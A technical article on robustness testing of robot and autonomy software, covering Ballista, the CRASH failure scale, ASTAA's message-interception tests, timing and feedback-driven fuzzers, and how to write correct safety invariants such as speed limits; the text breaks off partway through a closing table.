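# Robustness testing of autonomy software

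## Robustness testing and the software it is applied to

Robustness testing is a method in which a tool sends a program many automatically generated inputs, some normal and some abnormal. The tool records a failure whenever the program does something already known to be wrong, such as crashing, freezing or breaking a speed limit. Engineers developed the method in the 1990s to test operating systems and software libraries. In the early 2010s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) began applying it to autonomy software, the programs that robots, unmanned vehicles and drones use to sense their surroundings, choose what to do and move.

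For example, the components of a mobile robot exchange data packets that include its current speed. While the robot drives, the test tool replaces that speed with NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. A monitor, a separate program that only observes, checks whether the robot still obeys its speed limit. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) report that one robot kept accelerating past its limit. Checking whether NaN is greater than the limit returns false, so the software never registered that the robot was going too fast. The testers could count this as a failure without deciding how a robot should respond to a speed of NaN, because it must not exceed the limit in any case.

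### Robustness, fuzzing and oracles

The usual definition of robustness comes from a 1990 glossary of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers, which calls software robust to the extent that it keeps working correctly when its inputs are invalid or it is under stress from its environment. For example, a program may run short of memory or processor time, or receive data that make no sense. The NREC group's tool, ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), mainly tests how software handles invalid inputs, as did its predecessor, Ballista.

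Software can receive bad data even when nobody is attacking it. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) were concerned with bad data caused by bugs in neighbouring modules and by operating conditions that the developers did not foresee. Their example is the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket's flight 501. One root cause was navigation software reused from Ariane 4 that could not cope with the new rocket's different flight conditions.

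A robustness test normally treats the system under test (the program, component or whole robot that receives the inputs) as a black box. The tester uses the system's external interfaces and does not look at the source code, which buyers of commercial components often cannot get. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* lists testing without source code among the practical advantages of ASTAA.

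Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is the crudest black-box method. It sends random data to the interface to see what breaks. A group at the University of Wisconsin did this to Unix programs in the 1990s and watched for crashes and hangs. Random data are easy to generate, but most of them are uninteresting as tests. A generator that draws 32-bit integers evenly will produce the largest one about once in four billion tries, yet that is the sort of value programmers tend to forget to handle.

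Every automatic test also needs an oracle, a rule or procedure for deciding whether the observed behaviour is correct. In functional testing, which checks whether a program does its job, the oracle takes the most work. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a restaurant robot in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a survey of 247 papers on robot testing. The tester places the robot in the kitchen, sends it the coordinates of Table 3 and specifies the correct behaviour in advance: a path without collisions, a speed that never exceeds 0.8 metres per second, a stop within 0.3 metres of the table and a signal that the task is complete. If the tester instead sends infinity as one of the coordinates, there is no correct route to specify, and nobody has time to work out the correct behaviour for ten thousand such inputs. A robustness test therefore checks only the requirements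 that apply to every input. In this example, the navigation program must not crash or hang, and the robot must not exceed 0.8 metres per second.

Kropp and colleagues call "doesn't crash, doesn't hang" an almost trivial specification, and automation depends on that simplicity. The operating system can report whether a process ended abnormally, and a watchdog timer can catch a process that never returns. The tool can therefore check the outcome of each query (one generated input, or one run with altered inputs) without human judgment. However, a pass is only weak evidence of correctness, since a restaurant robot that drives to the wrong table at a safe speed also passes.

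Tests with such a weak oracle can still expose defects that tests based on the source code tend to miss. Structural testing measures how much of the existing code a set of tests runs. If a programmer forgot to check for an empty list, the tests can run every line of the program without revealing the omission, because the missing check has no line to run. Sending an empty list as input tests that case directly.

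Robotics researchers have published rather little on this kind of testing. Chur and colleagues classified eight papers as fuzz testing and 41 as field-based testing, where developers run the robot in its working environment or use data recorded there. They searched titles and abstracts for "robot" and "test" and then added 49 papers by hand, so their counts may well miss work on self-driving cars that never used the word "robot".

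### Ballista and the CRASH scale

ASTAA descends directly from Ballista, a tester for operating systems that Koopman, Siewiorek and their students built at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1990s with funding from the U.S. defence research agency DARPA. Ballista replaces the random numbers of fuzzing with a dictionary, organised by data type, of values that programmers are likely to have mishandled. For an integer, the dictionary holds 0, 1, −1, the largest integer and numbers around the powers of two. For a pointer (the address of a piece of memory), it holds the null pointer and the address of memory that the program has already freed. The values for a file include one that was deleted after it was opened.

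This arrangement meant the method took little work. Kropp and colleagues wanted to test 233 functions of POSIX, the standard interface of Unix-like operating systems, and those functions took arguments of only 20 types. With 190 values across the 20 types, they could test all 233 functions without having to describe what any of them was for.

For each test, Ballista first builds whatever the chosen values require, for instance by creating a file, writing to it and opening it for reading. It then calls the function once, records the outcome and undoes the preparations so that they don't affect the next test. Ballista tests every combination of the argument values in its dictionary. For example, the function `read`, which copies data from a file into memory, takes a file, a buffer and a length. The dictionary had 13, 15 and 16 values for these, which gives 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. When there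 were more than 5,000 combinations, Ballista tested a pseudo-random sample of 5,000. Kropp and colleagues compared such samples with exhaustive runs and found failure rates within one percentage point of each other.

The dictionary contains normal values as well as exceptional ones because a bad value that a function handles correctly can hide another that it does not. On several operating systems, the function `write` returned normally when called with a length of zero, even if its pointer argument was null. With a valid length, the same null pointer caused a memory violation. A tester who sent only bad values would have missed this fault.

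Ballista also made failures easier to repeat than random testing did. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening*, Koopman said that people had known for years how to crash operating systems, but their tests involved a lot of randomness, whereas Ballista could trace a crash to a single input. The dictionary grew with experience. NaN was not among its nine floating-point values in 1998, but twenty years later Hutchison and colleagues gave it as a typical Ballista input.

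The Carnegie Mellon group classified failures on a scale of five grades whose initials spell CRASH. *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* (Koopman, Sung and colleagues, 1997) had defined the scale a year before the first Ballista paper.

| Grade | What happens | How the tester notices |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The failure spreads beyond one task; often the whole operating system crashes or hangs | The test computer stops answering a second computer that watches it |
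| Restart | One task hangs, and somebody has to kill and restart it | The task stops answering, but the operating system still lists it as active |
| Abort | One task ends abnormally, for example after touching memory it may not use | The task disappears |
| Silent | The call reports success although its arguments were invalid | The log shows a success where an error code belongs |
| Hindering | The call returns an error code that points to the wrong cause | The log shows an error code that does not fit the invalid argument |

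A tester can recognise Catastrophic, Restart and Abort failures without knowing what the function does, but recognising Silent and Hindering failures requires knowing which error code the call should have returned. Koopman and colleagues managed this in 1997 for a handful of common system calls and 2,059 test cases. Kropp and colleagues, with 233 functions to test, saw no way to do it without detailed information about each one, and Ballista left both types of failure out. A function with no failures recorded by Ballista may therefore still accept invalid input without reporting an error.

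The letters are ordered by severity for someone using an office workstation. Koopman and colleagues point out that a designer of fault-tolerant systems might rank the grades quite differently. Such a designer assumes that a faulty part stops at once and visibly, so that a spare can take over, and Restart and Silent failures violate that assumption. The office ranking also suits robots poorly. Hutchison and colleagues observe that a vehicle that exceeds its speed limit near people can do far more harm than one whose software aborts and leaves it stationary.

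In the 1998 tests, between 42% and 63% of the functions on each of ten POSIX systems failed at least one query. The overall failure rates ran from 9.99% for IBM's AIX to 22.69% for QNX, an operating system for embedded computers. Kropp and colleagues calculated these rates by averaging the failure rates of the individual functions, so that `read`, with its 3,120 queries, would not outweigh a function such as `close`, which takes a single argument. On three of the ten systems, one function crashed the entire operating system. The percentages exclude those crashes because a crash tended to destroy the records.

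The project continued for several more years. *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) extended the comparison to 15 POSIX systems, and *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) reported more than two million tests on six variants of Windows and on Linux. According to Hutchison and colleagues, the project tested 30 systems in all. Most of them had failure rates above 10%, and the testers found 57 functions that could crash the whole operating system when called once with invalid arguments.

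The 10% rate is how often functions fail when given values that experienced programmers chose as likely to cause trouble. Kropp and colleagues say they do not mean it to predict failures in normal use. It is also not a count of bugs, since one missing check can make hundreds of queries fail. The 57 functions that could crash the whole system are harder to dismiss, because these were widely used commercial products and one bad argument in an ordinary program was enough to stop everything else on the machine.

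### Why one function call is too little for a robot

Hutchison and colleagues write that autonomy software differs from operating systems in being stateful, temporal, distributed and cyber-physical. Each of these properties makes the software harder to test with a single function call.

*Stateful* means that the software keeps a large internal record of the world and of its own task. A robot with a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) builds a map as it moves and updates it in new areas. An operating system has state too, but much of it is incidental, such as which files are open, and Ballista could create that state with a few lines of code before each call. A half-explored building and a half-finished mission are harder to set up. If the tester sends a bad obstacle position to a robot that has just started and has neither map nor goal, the software will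 probably discard it before reaching the code that would have mishandled it.

*Temporal* means that order and timing matter. Much traditional software takes an input and returns an output, and it makes no difference whether this happens now or ten seconds later. But a mobile robot drives to a point, gathers data on the way and uses them to choose the next point, so a correct command can be dangerous just because it comes at the wrong moment. Powell, Arlat and colleagues at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse studied this in the lowest software layer of a robot, which has to protect itself against requests that arrive when its current state does not allow them. A test that makes only one call cannot produce such a fault, because the fault depends on the order of calls. The test also ends too soon to show the effect of a bad value that enters a filter, mixes with later readings and causes damage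 several cycles later. Ballista had already encountered this limit on one version of Digital Unix, where the system seemed to crash only after two or three test cases in a row, probably because the first call had damaged something that a later call used.

*Distributed* means that the software has many separate components, which communicate over a network instead of calling one another's functions. The components exchange packets of data called messages, and each named value in a message is a field. A message about the robot's motion may begin with a timestamp and a sequence number, followed by fields for position, orientation and velocity. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of libraries and tools for this kind of communication. In ROS, for example, one component publishes laser readings under a named topic, and any component that needs them subscribes to that topic.

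The natural place for a tester to insert a bad value is therefore a message field. The Ballista dictionary still works quite well here, because fields have data types just as function arguments do, and NaN is as troublesome in a velocity field as in a function call. However, the tester can no longer easily match one call to one result, because components run at different rates and react to several streams of messages at once. A fault that enters at the laser may first become visible in the motor commands.

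*Cyber-physical* means that the software controls physical parts through feedback loops. The controller of a robot arm reads the arm's position, compares it with the intended one, sends a command to the motor and reads the position again. Suppose a tester replaces the real sensor's readings with invented ones. The controller commands a movement, the next invented reading shows that the arm has not moved, and the controller commands a stronger movement. The controller's behavior after that is poor evidence about the robot, because the real arm would have moved and the reading would have changed. The test therefore has to leave the loop intact while corrupting something inside it. ASTAA does this by changing selected fields of live messages while the rest of the system runs normally, which its builders call interception testing.

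Physical parts also change what counts as a failure. A robot arm can hit a person while every process on the computer is running normally. ASTAA therefore checks for crashes and hangs, as Ballista does, and also checks safety invariants, which are properties that must hold throughout a run, such as a speed limit.

Some parts of a robot's software present few of these difficulties. A library that converts coordinates between frames of reference takes an input and returns an output, much as an operating-system function does, so the old kind of test still works on it.

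### The ASTAA bug study

Most of what is known about how autonomy software fails under such tests comes from the NREC group's records. The centre develops robots for industry and government, which gave the group access to large systems that outsiders rarely see. A U.S. military programme for test technology paid for the work. Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues applied ASTAA to 17 robots, autonomy systems and robotics libraries. They included humanoid robots, industrial arms, the motion planning software of an autonomous helicopter, the planning system of an unmanned naval vessel and a kit that makes ordinary ground vehicles autonomous.

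The published analysis by Hutchison and colleagues covers only four years of bug reports, with more than 150 bugs from 11 projects, because the owners of some systems did not allow the group to disclose results even in aggregate. The group says it has no reason to expect different results from the omitted systems, but readers cannot check this.

Most of the systems in the study were prototypes, generally between levels 4 and 6 of the U.S. Department of Defense's nine technology readiness levels. The scale runs from basic scientific principles at level 1 to a system proven in actual operation at level 9. At level 4, developers have shown in a laboratory that the components work. At level 5, they have shown this in surroundings that resemble the intended ones, and at level 6, they have demonstrated a prototype of the system or subsystem in such surroundings. The systems had not yet gone through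 the years of correction that a product in daily use receives.

The bug reports came from ordinary testing work and were not written for statistical analysis, so three of the paper's authors classified each bug on several questions, such as how many fields a tester had to alter to trigger it and which kind of check had caught it. They worked independently from the same definitions, then compared answers and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper gives no figure for how often they agreed before the discussion, so it is hard to say how much the classifications depended on judgement. Some reports had too little detail to answer every question, which is why the percentages do not always add up to 100 and the number of bugs behind them varies by question.

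## How the test inputs are generated

ASTAA builds its tests from a description of the messages that a robot's components exchange and a dictionary of values that software tends to mishandle. A person writes the description once for each robot. The dictionary stays the same for every robot, and the tool combines the two automatically.

### One test from specification to run

Suppose a small delivery robot runs on ROS and has a wheel controller, a laser scanner and a navigation program. The tester first writes what Hutchison and colleagues call a test specification. It lists the channels the components use to communicate, the message types on each channel, and the fields in each message with their data types. It also gives the steps for starting and shutting down the robot, and the invariants that a monitor checks during the run. Testers can usually find all this in the robot's documentation.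 One entry might state that the wheel controller publishes an `Odometry` message on the `/odom` channel twenty times a second, containing the forward speed as a 64-bit floating-point number.

As with Ballista, the tool needs only the data type to choose bad values. For a floating-point field, the dictionary might hold NaN, plus and minus infinity, zero, the largest finite number and a few ordinary numbers. For a list, it might hold an empty list and a very long one. The NREC group started with values from earlier work and added more during the project. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists four places where testers can insert such values: the arguments of subroutine calls, data passed between modules, messages on a vehicle's internal network and recorded sensor data.

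*LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of weaknesses in the open-source driving software Autoware, points out that typed messages don't keep bad values out. The type only guarantees that the field contains a 64-bit floating-point number, and the standard for such numbers includes NaN and infinity. One of these values can make a machine dangerous. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, describes a robot that began to windmill unsafely when the testers sent it infinity as a joint angle.

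ASTAA writes each alteration as a policy, which names a channel, a message type, a field, a start time, an end time and a value. For the delivery robot, one policy could read:

```
for all messages of type Odometry on channel /odom
between 12.0 s and 14.0 s,
set field forward_speed to NaN
```

At twenty messages a second, this policy changes one field in about forty messages. The position, the heading and the other fields stay as the wheel controller sent them, and so does every message before 12 seconds and after 14. The channel, type and field come from the specification, and the value comes from the dictionary. ASTAA draws the start and end times at random. A test case is a file that lists such policies. A second policy could, for example, empty the list of laser readings during the same two seconds.

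To run the test, ASTAA intercepts messages between the components and rewrites the matching ones. A translator called a protocol module unpacks each message from the network's format and repacks it afterwards. The group wrote modules for ROS and for CAN, a network that connects the electronic units inside a vehicle, and can reuse them on any robot with the same kind of network. Meanwhile, the monitor reads the messages and checks the invariants. If the delivery robot drives faster than its limit after 12 seconds, the tool records a failure.

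The same test case can give different results on different days. Because of sensor noise and small timing differences, the robot may be driving down a corridor after 12 seconds in one run and turning a corner at that point in the next. ASTAA therefore logs every message, altered or not, so that developers can see what the robot received in the run that failed.

### How many fields a test has to alter

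The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of fields changed at once. Suppose a message has 20 fields and the dictionary holds 15 values for each. Changing one field at a time gives 20 × 15 = 300 tests. There are 190 pairs of fields and 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of values for each pair, so changing two fields at a time gives 42,750 tests. Changing all 20 fields at once gives 15²⁰, or about 3.3 × 10²³, tests.

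Robot tests are also slow, because the robot or its simulation has to start up and carry out part of a mission. At five minutes per run, the 300 tests take 25 hours and the 42,750 tests take about five months. Nobody could finish the full set. These figures cover only one message type, altered at one moment of the mission.

The method is therefore practical only if tests that change very little can find many of the bugs. Hutchison and colleagues examined this by measuring how many fields a tester must alter in a normal run, and how many times, to trigger a bug. They call this measure mutation dimensionality. In their records, 42% of the bugs (61) needed one bad value in one field, sent once. Another 22% (32) needed bad values in several fields, all in a single message. Only 8% (12) needed repeated bad values, and just one of those involved more than one type of message.

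About 5% of the bugs appeared without any alteration. Most of these were configuration errors, such as a library call that still used the format of an older version. The group was surprised to find so many, and suspects its tests ran code that the developers' own tests had not run.

Of the 105 bugs for which the paper gives a number of alterations, 93 needed only one bad message. This share probably overstates how simple the bugs in such software are, because random testing finds bugs that need one change far sooner than bugs that need five particular changes in five messages. Many of the latter may remain undiscovered in the 11 projects. Still, the figures support starting with the 300 single-field tests, which take few resources to run and would have exposed the largest group of known bugs.

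A recent bug in Nav2, a navigation system for ROS 2, allows a single message to corrupt memory. According to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-26011*, anyone on the robot's network can send the localisation program an initial position with extreme covariance values, which express how uncertain the position is. The program then computes a negative list index and writes to memory it should not touch. The only check is an assertion, which stops the program if a condition is false, but the compiler removes it from release builds. A tester running the debug build would therefore see the program stop, while the release build that robots use would continue with corrupted memory.

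### Why altering real messages works better than inventing them

Many of the ASTAA bugs had high dimensionality by another common definition, the number of conditions that must hold for a failure to occur. Bugs commonly constrained 10 to 14 fields. For instance, one robotic vehicle could break its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared the speed with the limit without first taking the speed's absolute value. To expose this bug with invented messages, a tester would have to set the gear correctly, and presumably also the operating mode, the stop signal and several other fields. When the vehicle is actually reversing, all of those fields already hold suitable values.

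Suppose a bug appears only when 14 of a message's 20 fields each meet a certain condition, and a random generator meets each condition one time in ten. A message generated from scratch would trigger the bug about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. If the tester instead takes a real message from normal operation that already meets 13 of the conditions, and randomly changes the remaining field, about one attempt in ten triggers the bug. The tester doesn't know in advance which field to change, but there are only 20 to try.

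Interception is laborious to set up. On a shared network, components receive each other's messages directly, so the testing tool cannot change a message in transit. Testers have to replace the shared connection with a star, in which each component connects only to a central gateway that forwards the messages. On a physical robot, this requires changing the wiring. In a simulation, testers have to reroute the channels, which increases the load on the network. In return, the control loops stay closed, and testers can check things they could not check otherwise, such as whether a controller stays stable when it receives an occasional false reading among the true ones.

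Testers can use log replay for parts of a robot that have no feedback loop, such as coordinate conversion libraries and many planners. They record the messages from a normal run, change some fields, and play the recording to a single component running on its own. This takes little extra work because many robots already have software for recording and playing back messages, and it does not require a simulation of the whole robot. The ASTAA project found more than half of its bugs by testing subsystems separately, and the project team traced many of them to conditions that could arise in the complete system.

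Replayed sensor data, like invented readings, does not respond to the program's actions, which makes it unrealistic inside a feedback loop. For example, if a false obstacle makes the navigation program steer left, the next recorded position still comes from a robot that drove straight.

A recording also contains only the situations that occurred while it was being made. To test others, a tester can write a set-up sequence that puts the component into a chosen state and then send the component an invented message. For the navigation program, the sequence might load a map, set a starting position and assign a goal. Hutchison and colleagues call this injection with constructors. It gives the tester more control over the component's state than replay does, but somebody has to write each sequence by hand. The method also fails for control loops, which still need continuous feedback after the set-up.

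A fourth method, interleaving, leaves the live messages unchanged and adds invented ones between them. The control loops keep running because the real feedback still arrives. Adding messages to a network is much easier than changing or removing them. *LLMSec-AV* explains that in ROS 2, any participant on the network can publish to a channel unless the operator has set up optional security plugins.

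However, the real feedback limits what interleaving can test. If the tester adds a false speed to a channel that carries twenty real speeds a second, a real one replaces it within 50 milliseconds, perhaps before any component has used it. The tester also cannot combine a real position with a false speed in the same message, because the real message passes through unchanged. Interleaving works better for messages that arrive rarely, like the initial position in the Nav2 bug. Hutchison and colleagues consider interception the more powerful method and used interleaving where interception was impractical.

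### The normal messages around a bad value

Many bugs appear only if the robot receives normal messages before the bad value, after it, or both. Hutchison and colleagues call these scaffolding messages. Of the 133 bugs they could classify by whether scaffolding was needed, 74 needed it. Of those, 36 needed only start-up messages, which initialise the system or bring it into the right mode. Another 14 needed only later messages, and 24 needed both.

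The later messages give a bad value time to cause a failure, for example by passing through a filter. A test that ended right after sending the bad value would have missed the 38 bugs that needed later messages, and one that sent it to a freshly started component would have missed the 60 that needed start-up messages. Interception supplies both kinds of message without extra work because the rest of the robot keeps sending its normal messages throughout.

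ASTAA's builders designed it on the assumption that scaffolding would matter, and they did not run a simpler tool on the same robots for comparison. The reverse-gear bug and the filter example still make the result easy to believe. The 59 bugs that needed no scaffolding are just as useful to know about, since a tester with little time could find them by sending single messages, much as Ballista made single calls.

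Some fields are better left unaltered, because a bad value in them prevents the rest of the message from having any effect. Hutchison and colleagues list timestamps, sequence numbers, values that indicate how to read the rest of the message, and strings such as version numbers. The communication software often checks these fields before the robot's own programs receive the message. If the sequence number is invalid, the software may discard the whole message, including the bad speed the tester wanted to try. The group found that altering these fields mostly produced rejected messages or early assertion failures, which hid more serious faults.

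This rule saves time, but it doesn't mean those fields are safe. Koopman and Wagner report that ASTAA found failures caused by clocks that jump or run backwards and by software that accepts outdated data. It makes sense to alter timestamps only in a separate set of tests.

### Valid requests at the wrong time

In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues looked for failures caused by the timing of valid requests. They worked independently of the NREC group and changed the order of requests rather than the values in them.

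The system under test was the lowest software layer of Dala, an experimental robot that LAAS set up as a planetary rover. This layer has five modules, which handle the wheels, the laser scanner, the map, navigation and the radio link. A higher layer sends them requests to start or stop activities, without waiting for one request to finish before sending the next. The lowest layer can protect the rover from a badly timed request by rejecting it or by interrupting the activity that conflicts with it.

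The researchers wrote one correct script by hand, in which the rover drives to given places, takes scientific photographs and communicates with an orbiter. A partly automated procedure then produced 300 altered scripts by deleting a request, inserting an extra one or swapping two. The higher layer rejected seven of them because they were obviously faulty. The researchers used the other 293 to test three versions of the lowest layer, with a simulated rover because a real one might have behaved dangerously.

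An altered script no longer describes a sensible mission, so the researchers ignored whether the rover completed it. They logged all requests and replies and checked the logs against 21 safety properties. Some properties require a module to be initialised before it starts any activity. Others require certain activities to finish before another begins, forbid two activities from running at the same time, or require an activity to stop when a higher-priority request arrives. The 293 runs took about 25 hours, and the analysis took another half hour.

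| Version of the lowest layer | Runs that hung | Runs that hung or had a wrong reaction | Runs without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenoM, the established version | 74 | 76 | 74.1% |
| BIP-A, an early version made with a formal design method | 42 | 80 | 72.7% |
| BIP-B, a later version with corrections | 1 | 12 | 95.9% |

The tests showed that BIP-A never rejected activities whose prerequisites were missing. Its developers had intended it to, but they had accidentally left the relevant part out of their model. The one hung run of BIP-B came from a defect in the program that translated the formally proven model into code, so the proof did not apply to the software that ran.

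The other 11 bad runs of BIP-B were probably not failures. Powell and colleagues examined them by hand and concluded that the analysis had put events in the wrong order. A module may finish an activity a moment before its reply appears in the log. If a new request arrives in between, the log shows the request first, and the module seems to have accepted it too early. The same effect can make a wrong reaction look right, so nobody has a reason to check the run.

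BIP-B might have done worse on a new set of altered scripts than it does in the table. Its developers had corrected several faults that the experiments on BIP-A revealed, and the researchers then ran all three versions on the same 293 scripts. The method did find faults, though, and it needed no formal description of how the software should behave.

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) used a tool called SaFUZZ to test small drones by varying the delay before a single command. The tester specifies a state of the drone, such as taking off, and a command from the pilot's remote control. SaFUZZ flies a simulated mission until the drone enters that state, waits for a random time within a chosen range and then sends the command.

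One of the commands tells the drone to leave its autonomous mission and hold its position. When this command arrived between 50 milliseconds and 1 second after the start of take-off, all 20 runs failed. Between 1 and 5 seconds, 65% of 20 runs failed. Between 5 and 10 seconds none did, so a test that used only a six-second delay would have missed the problem. In the 1-to-5-second range, every failure occurred while the autopilot was still in its standard stabilised mode, and commands that arrived after the mission software had taken control caused no failures.

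### Using earlier results to choose the next input

SaFUZZ runs tests in two rounds. After the first, it groups similar failures, picks examples from each group and runs further tests around them with different delays. Neither ASTAA's published method nor the LAAS experiments used early results to choose new tests.

Ordinary fuzzers have long used feedback of this kind, most often from code coverage. The fuzzer records which branches of the program each input runs, keeps the inputs that reach new branches, and modifies them to make its next inputs. On a robot, the code is spread over many programs, so ROZZ, an earlier tool by Xie, Bai and colleagues, combines the branch coverage of all the ROS programs involved in a task. *RoboFuzz*, another early feedback-driven tool for ROS, looked for errors that do not crash the software, such as behaviour that violates physical laws. *Enhancing ROS System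 Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* (2024) introduced R2D2, which is guided by the state of the running ROS 2 system.

Developers have also used feedback to test the simulators that such tests depend on. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Fuzz Testing for the Gazebo Robotic Simulator* describes GzFuzz, which learns which type of command to generate next. It found an average of 9.6 different bugs in Gazebo in 12 hours. Such bugs matter to robot testers because a faulty simulator can make a good robot fail a test or a bad one pass.

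*ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of feedback to test ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, aeroplanes and ground vehicles. The copter version alone has more than 4,000 configuration parameters and simulation settings, plus 164 commands. The researchers argue that coverage gives little indication of which inputs might cause problems when combined. Their tool therefore groups inputs that probably influence the same calculation and repeatedly chooses which group to test next.

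It forms the groups by reading the source code. For each function, it traces which variables go into a computed value, directly or through intermediate variables. It then compares the names of the original variables with those of the autopilot's inputs. For example, a variable with "vel" in its name matches inputs whose names contain "vel", "speed" or "spd". Two of the researchers checked 150 groups by hand and judged 131 accurate.

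Each group then gets a score that estimates how much there is to discover in it:

score = log₂(N + 1) + log₂(1 + M)

N is the number of intermediate variables in the calculation. M measures how well the names match. It rises with the number of matching words and falls when many inputs share the same words, because a common word is less informative. The researchers call the score entropy, after the measure of uncertainty in information theory, but it is a rule of thumb for complicated calculations with informative names.

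The tool chooses groups at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Suppose there are only two groups. The first has N = 3 and M = 3, which gives a score of 2 + 2 = 4. The second has N = 0 and M = 1, which gives a score of 0 + 1 = 1. The tool picks the first group 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time.

After picking a group of inputs, the tool starts a simulated vehicle on a mission with several waypoints. It then tries between 50 and 500 combinations of inputs from that group, stopping early if a bug appears. For each combination, it selects some of the inputs at random and gives them values, from the officially documented range where possible. It records a bug if the vehicle falls to the ground, moves steadily away from its next waypoint, or stops sending its regular heartbeat signal for two seconds.

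The tool then halves the group's score if the group has produced a bug, and lowers it gradually if not. In the example, a bug in the first group would reduce its score from 4 to 2 and its chance of selection from 80% to 67%. The tool drops groups whose score falls below 1. Lowering the scores keeps the tool from spending the whole day on one group that yields the same bug over and over.

In 24-hour runs, the tool found 87 distinct bugs across the three vehicle types, 78 of them new. For the copter, it found 60 bugs, compared with 34 for a version that picked inputs at random from the full list and 42 for a version that used the groups but chose among them at random. The scores therefore contributed more than the grouping did. However, the method needs the source code and sensibly named variables, so it would not work on the closed systems that ASTAA can test.

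Some of the 87 may also not be bugs in the usual sense. The inputs include settings that an operator can change, and some of these can stop a drone from flying by design. Wang and colleagues excluded such cases, for example a motor power limit too low for flight, but kept others where the software should have refused the setting or handled it better. In one, an excessive speed setting made a simulated delivery rover travel at 20 metres per second instead of 5, and the software marked waypoints as reached when the rover had never reached them. ArduPilot's developers have accepted 16 of the bugs for possible correction.

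As in the ASTAA study, most of these bugs needed very little to trigger them. Wang and colleagues attribute 77 bugs to a single input, 11 to two inputs and one to three, which adds up to 89, two more than their total. These counts are not directly comparable with mutation dimensionality, because the inputs are settings and commands, not message fields. In one of the two-input cases, the tool raised the maximum battery voltage setting slightly and lowered the minimum motor signal setting, both within their permitted ranges. Neither change alone affected the copter's stability, but with both, one motor shut down in flight and the copter crashed.

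## How a behaviour is judged wrong

A robustness test checks a run against a fixed list of behaviours that are wrong whatever the input, such as crashing or exceeding the speed limit. Testers therefore don't need to specify the correct behaviour for each input, as they do for a functional test, which compares what the program did with what it should have done.

The tester writes down condition B once and can then send the software any input. Such a condition also suits robots because, as Chur and colleagues note, they can often solve the same problem correctly in several ways. A drone that flies the same route twice takes slightly different paths because of sensor noise and timing. *Mithra*, by Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley, describes correct behaviour as an envelope of acceptable responses. A speed limit applies to every path in the envelope, so the tester doesn't have to choose one as the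 correct path.

Any poor action outside B therefore passes. The most awkward case is a robot that does not move, because standing still satisfies most safety rules. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) grades automated repairs of the Nav2 navigation software by how the robot behaves in simulation. A repair that sets the speed to zero never causes a collision, and even a check meant to confirm that the robot was working accepted a stationary robot. Tuzikov therefore added a control mission with no fault in it, in which the robot must perform as well as it did before the repair.

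A robustness tester can borrow this idea by ending each run with an ordinary delivery. It is then practical to specify the right outcome, because there is only one mission to consider. Someone also has to decide whether a robot that shut itself down after a bad message has failed the test, since its designers may have wanted a safe shutdown.

### Crashes and hangs

The weakest criteria need no knowledge of the robot at all. Hutchison and colleagues count a crash when a process ends with an error code or a core dump, a file in which the operating system saves the memory of a program that has just failed. They count a hang when a process stops communicating or responding. These correspond to the Abort and Restart grades of the CRASH scale. ASTAA usually detects them through ROS or by asking the operating system which processes are active. For one process, the two rules are:

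```
crash: the process ended with an error code or core dump
hang:  current time - time of its last message > T
```

The tester has to choose T, the length of silence that counts as a hang. If the wheel controller normally publishes twenty messages a second, two seconds of silence means forty missing messages, which is hard to explain as a delay. With a T of 0.1 seconds, a delay on a busy computer would look like a hang.

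ASTAA found a hang in a function that brings an angle into the range from −π to π by repeatedly subtracting 2π (about 6.28). This works for ordinary angles, but near 10¹⁷ neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16 apart, so the result of each subtraction rounds back to the original number and the loop never ends.

### Simple invariants and the speed limit

Hutchison and colleagues call an invariant simple if it compares a single quantity with a bound. They include limits on values, simple deadlines and checks on the shape of the output, such as the length of a list. For a delivery robot with a lifting platform, one of each might read:

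```
bound:    0 <= platform height <= 0.4 m, at every moment
deadline: time between successive odometry messages <= 0.15 s
shape:    every laser scan contains exactly 360 readings
```

A speed limit is also a simple invariant, but robot software often checks it incorrectly, and a tester who repeats the mistake in the monitor will miss the fault. Suppose the limit is 3 metres per second and the monitor's check is "if forward speed > 3, report a violation". This check misses a speed of NaN. It also misses a robot reversing at 6 metres per second, because −6 is less than 3. These are the same mistakes as in the NaN and reverse-gear bugs described earlier.

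Taking the absolute value solves the problem with reversing. If the robot can also move sideways, though, the tester may apply the limit to each direction separately and miss some violations. A robot moving at 2.5 metres per second forwards and 2.5 sideways obeys both limits, but its actual speed is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54 metres per second. In 2021, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, reported this fault in ArduPilot, where it occurred in normal operation, without altered input.

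The corrected check computes the length of the velocity and reports a violation unless that length is within the limit:

```
speed = sqrt(vx*vx + vy*vy)
if not (speed <= 3): report a violation
```

If either velocity component is NaN, the computed speed is also NaN. "NaN <= 3" is false, so the check "not (speed <= 3)" reports a violation. For a drone whose speed limit covers climbing and descending, the speed calculation must also include the vertical component.

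| Velocity (forward, sideways) in m/s | Forward speed > 3 | Either absolute value > 3 | Corrected check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| (−6, 0) | Passes | Violation | Violation |
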